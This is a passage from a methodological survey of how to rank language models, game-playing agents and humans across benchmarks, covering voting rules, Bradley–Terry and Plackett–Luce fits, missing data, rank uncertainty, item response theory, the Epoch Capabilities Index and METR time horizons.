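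An evaluator can reduce the influence of families by giving each family the same total weight and leaving out comparisons between its members. In the clone example, wins over B and C would count half a point each. The human would score 3, and B and C would score 2 each, which restores the original result. But the evaluator would have to decide what counts as a family. Two models from one company may have little in common, and different companies may sell adjusted versions of the same open model.

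### Reporting less than a full ranking

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must place every pair in order or declare a tie. A publisher can drop this requirement and leave some pairs unranked. The strictest rule of this kind places X above Y only if X does better on every test. In the clone example, B would rank above C, and the human would be unranked relative to both. Adding entrants can never change how existing entrants rank against each other under this rule, but on a diverse set of tests it might leave most pairs unranked.

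Gordienko and colleagues suggest a less strict method for cases where pairwise majority produces no overall winner. They find the smallest group of entrants whose members all beat every entrant outside it, and report that group as a shortlist. On OpenML, 19 of the 80 data sets had no overall winner, and for 18 of those the shortlist was smaller than the full field. Someone who needs a single entrant can choose from the shortlist by whatever matters most, such as accuracy.

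Another option is to give each entrant a range of possible ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini studied such ranges on MMLU in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* and found that models' ranks varied substantially between subjects. They argue that anyone naming the best model should account for this variation.

### When the field should matter

Some people consider it acceptable for the order to depend on which entrants are included. If we want to know how an entrant compares with its current rivals, the answer should change when the rivals do. For example, GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam depended on which test takers it was compared with.

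An entrant's rank can also indicate how far apart two others are. When a test ranks B first, C second and the human third, B's lead over the human must be larger than its lead over C. Borda roughly reflects this by giving B a two-point advantage over the human on that test. In the clone example, however, C provides this information about B's leads but not the human's, because C ranks below B on the three tests that the human wins. A field of many unrelated entrants would be fairer to both B and the human.

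Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues recommend reporting comparisons between two entrants separately from comparisons with the whole field. C's results are irrelevant to someone choosing between the human and B, because the human beats B on three of the five benchmarks. B does rank higher when entrants are ranked by how often they beat a randomly chosen rival, since it wins 70% of its comparisons and the human wins 60%. But few people would want that ranking when one of the three entrants is a weaker copy of another.

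## Missing and noisy results

In most of the voting examples so far, every entrant took every test. In practice, language models, game-playing agents and people have usually taken different ones. Researchers train most game-playing agents only on games and test most language models mainly on text, and they have human scores for only some of the games and text tests. The available results are also noisy, because a second run of the same test can produce a different order.

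### Groups with nothing in common

Suppose language models A and B have taken only text tests, and game agents P and Q have only played games. Elo ratings of 1,200 for A, 1,000 for B, 1,100 for P and 1,000 for Q fit the results. If we add 1,000 points to both P and Q, the ratings fit just as well, because the Elo formula uses only the gaps between ratings and no result compares a model with an agent. Yet the change puts both agents above both models, when A had ranked above P. There is "no basis for ranking" one group against the other in such cases, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014).

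Software may still print a combined list when no results compare language models with game agents. If everyone starts with the same Elo rating and each winner gains the points that the loser gives up, the average rating within each group never changes. Using the combined list therefore means assuming that the average language model is exactly as strong as the average game agent.

### A human as the only link

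Now suppose a person takes both kinds of test. The model beats the human on three text tests out of four, and the human beats the game agent on three games out of four, so the odds are 3 to 1 in both cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds between two entrants are the ratio of their strengths, so odds multiply along a chain:

odds of model beating agent = (3/1) × (3/1) = 9/1

The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that the language model will beat the agent 90% of the time, although the two never took the same test.

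This calculation assumes that the human is equally strong at text and at games. Another person might tie with the model on text but lose to the agent in three games out of four. Using that person as the link, the calculation would predict that the agent beats the model 75% of the time, although neither machine has changed. It is also unclear what kind of test the 90% refers to. The model would presumably win almost every text test, because the agent cannot read, but the agent might win most of the games.

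The prediction is imprecise even if one strength per entrant is the right model. If the human had taken 16 text tests and 16 games, the usual 95% range around the predicted 90% would run from about 65% to 98%, because the errors in the two comparisons add up.

A second link, such as having the language model play the games through a harness, would help to test the assumption. If the model lost most of the games to the agent, no single set of strengths would fit all the results. Direct comparisons such as those in *Agentick*, where language models and PPO attempted the same tasks, are therefore more informative than an indirect comparison through one person.

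Ratings may not exist even when comparisons link the groups. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that the model has a unique best fit only if a chain of wins leads from every entrant to every other. If the human beat the agent in every game, the agent would have no wins, and lowering its rating would always improve the fit. To fix this, *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* adds a small number of wins to both sides of every pair that has met. This produces unique ratings whenever the comparisons connect all the entrants, but the amount added can determine the gap between ratings. If the human won all four games, adding half a win to each side would make the human's odds of winning 9 to 1, while adding a tenth of a win would make them 41 to 1.

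Large leaderboards don't need to compare every pair. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) describes an earlier result that, when pairs are chosen at random, the number of opponents each entrant needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. The pairs are far from random when language models and game agents are linked only by one person who was compared with both.

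### Filling the gaps

The simplest way to handle missing scores is to average the ones an entrant has, but this rewards entrants that skip hard tests. If X scores 80% on an easy test and 40% on a hard one, it averages 60% and ranks below Y, which scores 70% on the easy test and skips the hard one.

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, extend the Borda count to missing scores. For each test, they consider every complete ranking that agrees with the known results. If X beat Y and Z did not take the test, Z could be first, second or third. X ranks above Z in two of these three rankings, so X gets two-thirds of a win over Z, and Y gets one-third. In general, an entrant in place r among k tested entrants gets

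(k + 1 − r) / (k + 1)

of a win over each untested entrant. Two untested entrants get half a win each against the other. The Borda count then adds up all these wins and part-wins.

The method gives an untested entrant half the available points, which treats a missing result as average. This can produce odd rankings when entrants skip tests for a reason. In the example with the human as the link, suppose the model wins nine of 12 text tests and the human wins three of four games.

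| Entrant | Points from text tests | Points from games | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 16.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Game agent | 12.0 | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| Human | 8.0 | 5.3 | 13.3 |

The agent ranks above the human, although the human won three of their four games. The agent gets one point for every text test it did not take, while the human, who took them, averages only two-thirds of a point per test. With these win rates, the agent ranks higher whenever there are more than twice as many text tests as games. Bradley–Terry would put the human above the agent, which at least agrees with the games they played. Filling gaps this way also lets a developer raise a model's score by skipping any test on which it would finish in the bottom half.

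Himmi and colleagues tested the new method by randomly deleting scores from four collections of language tasks, including GLUE and SuperGLUE. They compared each method's ranking before and after the deletions. When 5% to 40% of the scores were missing, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was more than 0.10 higher for the new method than for averaging the remaining scores.

This experiment shows that the ranking is stable when scores go missing at random. It is weaker evidence of stability when the ranking mixes language models with game agents, which have no text scores because they cannot take the tests. A stable ranking may also be inaccurate, since a method could give the same wrong ranking before and after scores are removed.

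Himmi and colleagues also calculate how far a pair's win rate must be from 50% before we can trust the order. With z shared tests and a chance of error δ, the margin is

√(−ln δ / 2z)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With δ at 5%, an entrant would need to win nine of ten shared tests, or 63 of 100. For many pairs of people, language models and game agents, even ten shared tests would be hard to find.

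### Leaving the gaps empty

Another approach is to rank only the entrants that took each test. *ONEBENCH to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) pools individual questions from many benchmarks and, for each question, ranks only the models that attempted it. It combines these partial rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings.

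Plackett–Luce gives each entrant a strength and builds a ranking from the top. The chance that an entrant takes the next place is its strength divided by the total strength of everyone not yet placed. If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of the ranking A > B > C is

3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3

The first fraction is the chance that A comes first, and the second is the chance that B then beats C. If B had not attempted the question, the probability of A > C would be 3/4. We fit the model by finding the strengths that make all the observed rankings most probable, so we don't need to guess where an absent entrant would have finished. But the model assumes that A's odds against C are 3 to 1 on every question, whoever else takes part. If the human were the only link, the model would make the same 90% prediction as Bradley–Terry.

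Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on four leaderboards, two for language models and two (VHELM and LMMs-Eval) for models that also accept images. Here are the Kendall correlations between each method's ranking and a reference ranking.

| Leaderboard | Plackett–Luce | Bradley–Terry | Borda | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
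| VHELM | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| LMMs-Eval | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The difference between Elo and Bradley–Terry probably comes from Elo's game-by-game updates, which depend on the order of the results. Borda did worst on the two image leaderboards, where the data were more varied and less complete.

The Plackett–Luce rankings remained close to the reference even after the researchers deleted 95% of the results at random. The method could therefore make testing up to 20 times cheaper. But random deletion from a large table usually leaves many links between entrants, as it did in Himmi and colleagues' experiment.

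The reference ranking ordered the models by average score, with each measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The high correlations therefore show that Plackett–Luce can reproduce this ranking using much less data, but not that it is better than averaging. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this reference is imperfect, but say that no other is available for real data.

### Sparse tournaments

Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers choose the true order. Lanctot and colleagues simulated tournaments to test Soft Condorcet Optimization, the rating method that minimizes a smoothed count of disagreements with the votes. They gave 20 players fixed skill levels and had them compete four at a time. Each player's performance in a contest was their skill plus random noise.

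The researchers chose the players for each contest either uniformly at random or by favouring players of similar skill, as many gaming sites do. After 100 contests, 23% of pairs had never met under skill matching, compared with 4% under random selection.

When at least 59% of pairs of entrants had never met, Soft Condorcet Optimization came closest to the true order, whether entrants were selected at random or matched by skill. Elo did about as well under random selection but worse under skill matching. Borda, approval voting and maximal lotteries made the most errors, especially under skill matching. Borda and approval voting give an entrant more chances to earn points the more often it competes, so its score partly depends on how often it competes.

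Ranked pairs was about as accurate as Soft Condorcet Optimization under skill matching. When fewer than half the pairs were missing, the pairs that ranked pairs put in the wrong order were also closer in true skill than those that Soft Condorcet Optimization did. Soft Condorcet Optimization therefore has an advantage mainly when the data are very sparse.

The simulation gave each player a single skill level. It shows how well the methods recover a single ranking from few results, but it does not test cases where one player is better at text and another at games.

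### Predicting Diplomacy games

Lanctot and colleagues also used 31,049 seven-player Diplomacy games played by 52,958 people. The average person played only about four games, and fewer than one in 2,000 pairs of people ever played each other. Because no one knows the true order of the players, they tested whether a ranking fitted to some of the games could predict the results of others.

The researchers split the data at random 50 times, each time using 28,049 games to fit the rankings and the other 3,000 to test them. Everyone in the test games also appeared in at least one game used for fitting. A seven-player game has 21 pairs of players, so a random ranking would put 10.5 pairs in the wrong order on average.

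| Method | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 21 | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.50 | 50.0% |
| Plurality | 8.57 | 59.2% |
| Elo | 8.34 | 60.3% |
| Copeland | 8.34 | 60.3% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization, sigmoid loss | 8.10 | 61.4% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization, convex loss | 8.05 | 61.7% |

For every three or four games, the best soft method predicted about one more pair correctly than Elo did. All the methods were much closer to guessing than to perfect prediction, which is not surprising with so few games per person.

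The comparison may also make the soft method look better than it is. Its errors on the test games fell as fitting continued, then rose again, probably because the ratings had started to fit the noise in the data. The figures of 8.10 and 8.05 are from the lowest points. Someone ranking players without access to the test games would need another way to decide when to stop fitting, and might do slightly worse.

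The tie between Elo and Copeland differs from an earlier result on the same data. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* found that Copeland and approval voting predicted games significantly better than Elo, while Borda did significantly worse. The later study changed the procedure slightly, which may explain part of the difference. In any case, the evidence that Copeland predicts these games better than Elo is weak.

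### Repeated runs

A complete table of results can still produce the wrong ranking if each result comes from a single attempt. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* measured this by running 20 language models 80 times on each of 120 olympiad-style mathematics questions. It then ranked the models using 72 methods, including voting rules, ratings and accuracy.

With all 80 runs, most methods ranked the models in almost the same order as average accuracy, and 22 gave exactly the same order. With one run per question, even the best methods had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.86 with the order from all 80 runs, so roughly 13 of the 190 pairs of models were in the wrong order. On the individual benchmarks, which had only 30 questions each, the best correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.86. For these tests, more runs would improve the ranking more than a different voting rule would.

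The study also added a run in which each model always chose its most likely next word. This made the single-run rankings vary less but did not always make them more accurate. When the four benchmarks were combined, the rankings' correlation with the order by accuracy over 80 runs fell from about 0.86 to 0.79. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates entrants with low Borda scores, was the most consistent with its own 80-run ranking but agreed less well with the accuracy order (0.81).

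People are harder to test repeatedly because they remember the questions and improve with practice. Testers can recruit more people instead, but the scores then vary because of differences between people as well as luck.

### Ranges of possible ranks

A leaderboard can show this uncertainty by giving each entrant a range of ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini calculate these ranges by testing every pair of models and correcting for the number of tests. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. If two of ten models are significantly better than X and five are significantly worse, X ranks between third and fifth.

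The width of the range depends on what we assume would change if we repeated the test. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 ways of wording the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 combinations as separate observations, they could clearly tell the models apart. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample from a larger set of subjects, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

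Both analyses use the same scores. The narrow ranges apply to these particular subjects and questions, while the wider ones suggest how the models might rank on new subjects. Someone choosing a model for general use needs the wider ranges. The equivalent for a ranking that combines text tests and games would be to treat whole benchmarks as the sample, and there are usually far fewer than 57 of them.

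A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a minimum difference in advance, such as two percentage points of accuracy, and counting one model as better only if its lead is significantly larger than that.

Another way to estimate the range of a model's rank is to resample the benchmarks. *TraceDance* (2026) compares nine language models on 107 small benchmarks built from records of real agent use. It draws 107 benchmarks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and ranks the models again. It repeats this 5,000 times and takes the middle 95% of each model's ranks as its range.

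| Model | Pass rate | 95% range of pass rate | 95% range of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 28.7–38.2% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% | 24.8–34.0% | 2–4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 24.2–33.2% | 2–5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5% | 24.3–32.8% | 2–5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.2% | 23.4–31.1% | 2–5 |

The other four models ranked between sixth and ninth. The data therefore support three groups of models but not a strict order from first to ninth.

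Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the draws, even though its range of pass rates overlaps with those of the models below it. This is possible because all the models were tested on the same benchmarks. A hard set of benchmarks lowers every model's pass rate, so the gap between two models varies less than their separate pass rates. Claude's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 4.2 points, with a 95% range of 1.7 to 6.6.

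*Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives two models the same rank if their ranges of scores overlap. This rule is simple and cautious, but it would hide Claude's clear lead in the *TraceDance* results. Comparing each pair directly is more informative when the entrants took the same tests.

Rankings based on people's votes are similarly uncertain. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that many apparent differences between models are not statistically significant, and that rankings vary with the length and subject of the prompt.

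### Choosing what to test next

More tests and repeated runs would narrow these ranges, but they cost money. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) reports that one run of an agent on a set of 50 programming tasks cost a median of $163 and as much as $1,600. Most of the benchmarks in the study recorded only one attempt per task.

Ndzomga suggests testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that all agents solve, or none do, produces only ties. More generally, if a share p of agents solve a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them solve it and 0.09 when 10% do.

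This rule reduced the number of tasks by 44% to 70% while largely preserving the order of the agents. It did not suit SciCode, a test of scientific programming, because only four of SciCode's 65 tasks fell in the middle range. When the test agents used a harness that had not been used to choose the tasks, the best selection methods still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but their predictions of the agents' full scores became much less accurate. Someone who needs only a ranking can therefore run fewer tasks than someone who needs the scores.

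*Active Evaluation of General Agents* studies how quickly ranking methods approach the correct ranking of agents as results arrive. In each round, a method chooses a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent and updates its ranking. Lanctot and colleagues tested the methods first on simulated data with eight agents and 50 tasks, then on published results for eight Atari players, including a human and one that plays at random.

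The table shows average errors over 10,000 rounds. For the full order, the error is the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order. For the top three, the error also counts agents that don't belong in the top three. The simulated results are for tasks whose rankings mostly matched the true order.

| Method | Simulated, full order | Simulated, top three | Atari, full order | Atari, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
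| Average score | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.260 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.019 |

Averaging scores was among the best methods on the simulated data but the worst of 16 on Atari. Averaging suited the simulation because the average scores on every task came from the same range of 0 to 100. It could also use the size of each gap between scores, while Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization counted a one-point lead, which could easily be due to noise, the same as a 60-point lead.

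The Atari result is harder to interpret because the true order is unknown. As the reference, the researchers used the Kemeny–Young order, which minimizes Kendall tau distance from the 57 game rankings. This favours Soft Condorcet Optimization, which is designed to approximate that order. Averaging normalized scores estimates a different order, so more data would not necessarily bring it closer to the reference. The error of 0.260 for averaging, or about seven of the 28 pairs, shows that the two approaches disagree about these agents, but not which is right. If the reference had been the order of the average normalized scores, averaging would have approached it with more data, and Soft Condorcet Optimization might have looked much worse.

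## Scales that keep the size of differences

Suppose a language model, a person and a game-playing agent take three tests. A year later, after they have all improved, they retake the third test. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed.

| Entrant | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 3, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 81 | 95 | 4 | 84 |
| Person | 80 | 30 | 2 | 82 |
| Game agent | 40 | 5 | 1 | 79 |

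Every test ranks the model first, the person second and the agent third. The model's one-point lead on test 1, which may be luck, counts as much as its 65-point lead on test 2. The ranking on test 3 doesn't show that the model failed 96% of the tasks, and it stays the same a year later, when all three complete about four-fifths of them.

Average scores keep the size of differences, but their units vary between benchmarks. Another approach is to estimate how difficult each task is and measure the models, agents and humans against that difficulty.

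### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where students who sat different exams need comparable results. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each entrant an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

An entrant has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if the question's difficulty equals the entrant's ability. The chance rises to 73% if the question is one unit easier and falls to 27% if it is one unit harder. Elo ratings use the same curve, with an opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty.

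If everyone answers every question, the Rasch model ranks entrants by their number of correct answers, so its scale differs from the raw scores only in the spacing between entrants. The model is more useful when entrants have taken different tests. Those tests must share either some questions, whose difficulty stays the same across tests, or some entrants, whose ability stays the same.

For example, suppose all the questions within an exam are equally hard, and entrant S gets 50% on exam 1 and 27% on exam 2. Exam 2 is then one unit harder than exam 1. If X gets 73% on exam 1 and Y gets 73% on exam 2, Y's ability is one unit above X's, and the model predicts that Y would get 88% on exam 1. With only the ranks, we would know only that X and Y both beat S. But the calculation assumes that S is equally good at both subjects, as did the earlier chain of comparisons through one person.

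Fuller versions of the model add up to three more numbers for each question:

P(correct) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope, also called discrimination, determines how sharply the question separates weaker entrants from stronger ones. The floor allows for guessing. On a question with four options it might be 0.25, and an entrant whose ability equals the difficulty would then have a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. A ceiling below 1 allows for careless mistakes by strong entrants or an error in the answer key.

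Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys. They fitted an item response model to the answers of 114 language models on about 19,000 questions and picked out questions on which stronger models were marked wrong more often than weaker ones. Among the 200 most suspicious, excluding questions with no clear answer, 95% had a wrong key, according to a check by several strong models. One official answer was that women in Japan are expected to lead business meetings. An ordinary ranking would penalize the strongest models on such questions.

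### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The researchers, from the research organization Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores for 179 language models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the full table. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because the method needs overlap between benchmarks. Then they looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit

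expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

As with Elo ratings, only the gaps affect the predictions, so the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, was fixed at 0. Its slope was fixed at 1 to set the size of a unit.

On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. A ranking would show only that each model beat the one before. Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. They found that progress roughly doubled in speed in the spring of 2024, but this is suggestive at best, because the same method falsely detected a change of pace in 38% of simulations in which progress was steady.

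One number per model fitted the scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. This is a weaker test than predicting new scores, because those scores were part of the fit. Some of the errors had a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

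Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). The current version estimates a range of plausible values for each model and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Epoch AI reports that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

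The same lead on the index can produce different score gaps on different benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. Going from 145 to 150 on the index raises a model's expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The even spacing of the scale is also a convention. In the Rasch model, we could replace every ability and difficulty with its exponential and write the chance of success as ability / (ability + difficulty). The predictions would be the same, but abilities of 1, 2 and 3 would become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. For a similar reason, the online essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a 15-point gap doesn't necessarily mean the same amount of intelligence everywhere on the scale. A model with an index of 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one with 130.

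The index also depends somewhat on which models and benchmarks are included. Capabilities and difficulties are estimated in a single fit, so a new model's results can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and, in turn, the estimated capabilities of older models. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

### Placing people on the index

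Epoch AI's index covers only AI models, but General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* added people by taking published human scores on the benchmarks and treating each group of people as another model. The results below are on the original scale, where WinoGrande is 0.

| Entrant | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
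| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The lab got a sensible-looking order of the human groups only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Most of the average human's scores came from common-sense tests, which earlier language models found hard, so doing well on them counted for a lot in the fit. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, they scored 22%, slightly below chance.

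Because the lab kept the benchmarks on which humans and models seemed to agree about difficulty, the sensible order isn't evidence that the two agree in general. Most human groups also had only two to four scores each, so one unusual study could change a group's position a lot.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The method fits the same S-shaped curve as item response theory, using the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty.

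Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Each fourfold increase in task length then lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, so the model should succeed on about 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon describes the tasks rather than the model's speed, so a model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

This unit is easier to understand than a point on the Epoch scale, and the two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had measured, and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation. One extra unit of capability corresponded to a horizon about 40 times as long.

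The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026 and uses over a hundred software tasks. It added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that, by this version's estimates, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the choice of tasks affects what the horizon measures, and that even the new set has few tasks that the latest models fail. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

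The unit is based on how long experts take, but experts are not themselves scored on the scale. A four-hour task is one that takes an expert four hours, and the scale doesn't measure how often an average person would complete it. The unit would also be of little use for Atari games with a five-minute limit, because an easy game and a hard one can both take the full five minutes.

### Rating what a task demands

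*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates the difficulty of a question by what it demands, without using anyone's results. It defines 18 scales for these demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and each runs from 0 to "5 or above". On the science scale, level 1 is elementary-school knowledge, level 3 is high school and level 5 is graduate study.

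GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five people also rated a sample of these questions, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

An entrant's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly, counting only questions that don't demand a higher level on any other scale. In the 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Adding another model wouldn't change its ability either, which is an advantage over the Borda count and the Epoch index.

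The scales can also explain why one entrant does well on some benchmarks and badly on others. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, though both test mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative reasoning ability was 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2, while OlymMATH Hard questions require about level 4 and sometimes 5.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. On kinds of task the program had not seen, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 across the 15 models. These values are well above chance (0.5), but many individual answers remain unpredictable.

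These scales can include people too. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want each level to correspond to a share of the world's population. If each step is a factor of ten, one person in ten can answer a level-1 question and one in a hundred can answer a level-2 question. They started from human results on tests such as PISA and TIMSS, two international school assessments. Since no test has sampled the whole world, they asked a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done, given the age, schooling and other details of those tested. The best version had low errors when they checked such estimates against real subgroups, but nobody can check the estimates for people whom no test has reached.

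The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab considered that step too fragile. In *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions*, it used the results of 13- and 14-year-olds on 183 TIMSS questions directly. It defined a hypothetical student, roughly one in the top fifth, who solves every question that at least 20% of real students solved and fails the rest. Language models overtook this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every skill the lab could compare. A real student in the top fifth would miss some easy questions and solve some hard ones, so the comparison is only approximate.

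The first version of the scales has two other limits that matter in late 2026. No question is rated above 5, a level the best models in the lab's analysis had already passed. All the questions are text, so the scales do not yet cover game-playing agents. The developers, writing as the ADeLe Team, have asked for help with new versions that cover agents and images.

### Whether a hard task is hard for everyone

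All of these methods assign a task the same difficulty, or the same set of demands, no matter who attempts it. The table at the start of this section shows how results can conflict with this. If the model and the person each had a single ability, the model's lead over the person would have to be the same on both tests. But if the tasks within each test are equally hard, the lead is 0.06 units on test 1 and 3.8 units on test 2.

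In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such conflicts among 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. They extended the Rasch model by placing the language models and questions on a map. A language model does better on questions close to it than its ability predicts.

One task on the map, Web of Lies, has only yes-or-no answers. BgGPT got all 122 "yes" questions right and all 128 "no" questions wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the reverse. Which questions were hard therefore depended on the model, probably because each model gave the same answer every time.

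Such habits can greatly affect rankings. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of which answer was correct, a version of Phi-3-mini fell from 396th to 814th and a DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The typical model moved 61 places. Phi and DeepSeek had differed by only 14 correct answers in total, though on 2,158 questions only one of them was right. That disagreement alone proves little, because two equally able models with a 50% chance on each question would disagree on about half of them.

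The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. In a separate test of 17 models, the ranking's correlation with one based on the full text of the answers fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after a similar adjustment.

Difficulty can also change when only the problem's language changes. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 language models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and estimated the difficulties separately in each. The average correlation between the difficulties in two languages was 0.50. It was 0.72 for German and Russian but only 0.19 for French and Telugu. The average correlation between slopes was only about 0.10, so a question that separates strong models from weak ones in one language may not do so in another.

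The ranking of the models was much more stable than the problem difficulties. When Dhar and colleagues kept only the half of the problems that were most informative under the Rasch model, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking on the full set, even for models whose results were not used to select the problems.

If translation can do this to language models, we should expect larger differences between models and people. Romero and colleagues argue that human and AI errors are correlated, citing simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where both fail more often as problems get longer or harder. This supports a common scale within one kind of task, but an anagram could still be harder than a chemistry question for people and easier for models.

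Results from whole benchmarks suggest that people and models often don't find the same tasks hard. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) notes that most people do very well on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and score near chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. No single difficulty scale can rank the two benchmarks correctly for both groups. In the earlier Atari results, the human similarly came first on many games but ranked low on most of the others.

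The lab responded by giving each entrant four abilities, which it named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and legacy question answering. This predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability did. By the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists on agentic tasks, and still behind experts on fluid intelligence. Experts may no longer lead on fluid intelligence, since GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September.

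Estimating four abilities takes far more data than estimating one, and only 6% of the table had scores. The fit didn't settle on one answer until the lab assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average human on fluid intelligence.

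These comparisons use total scores on each benchmark. A more direct test would give the same questions or games to people, language models and game-playing agents, estimate the difficulty of each question or game separately for each group, and check how well the estimates match.

### When a fitted scale is worth it

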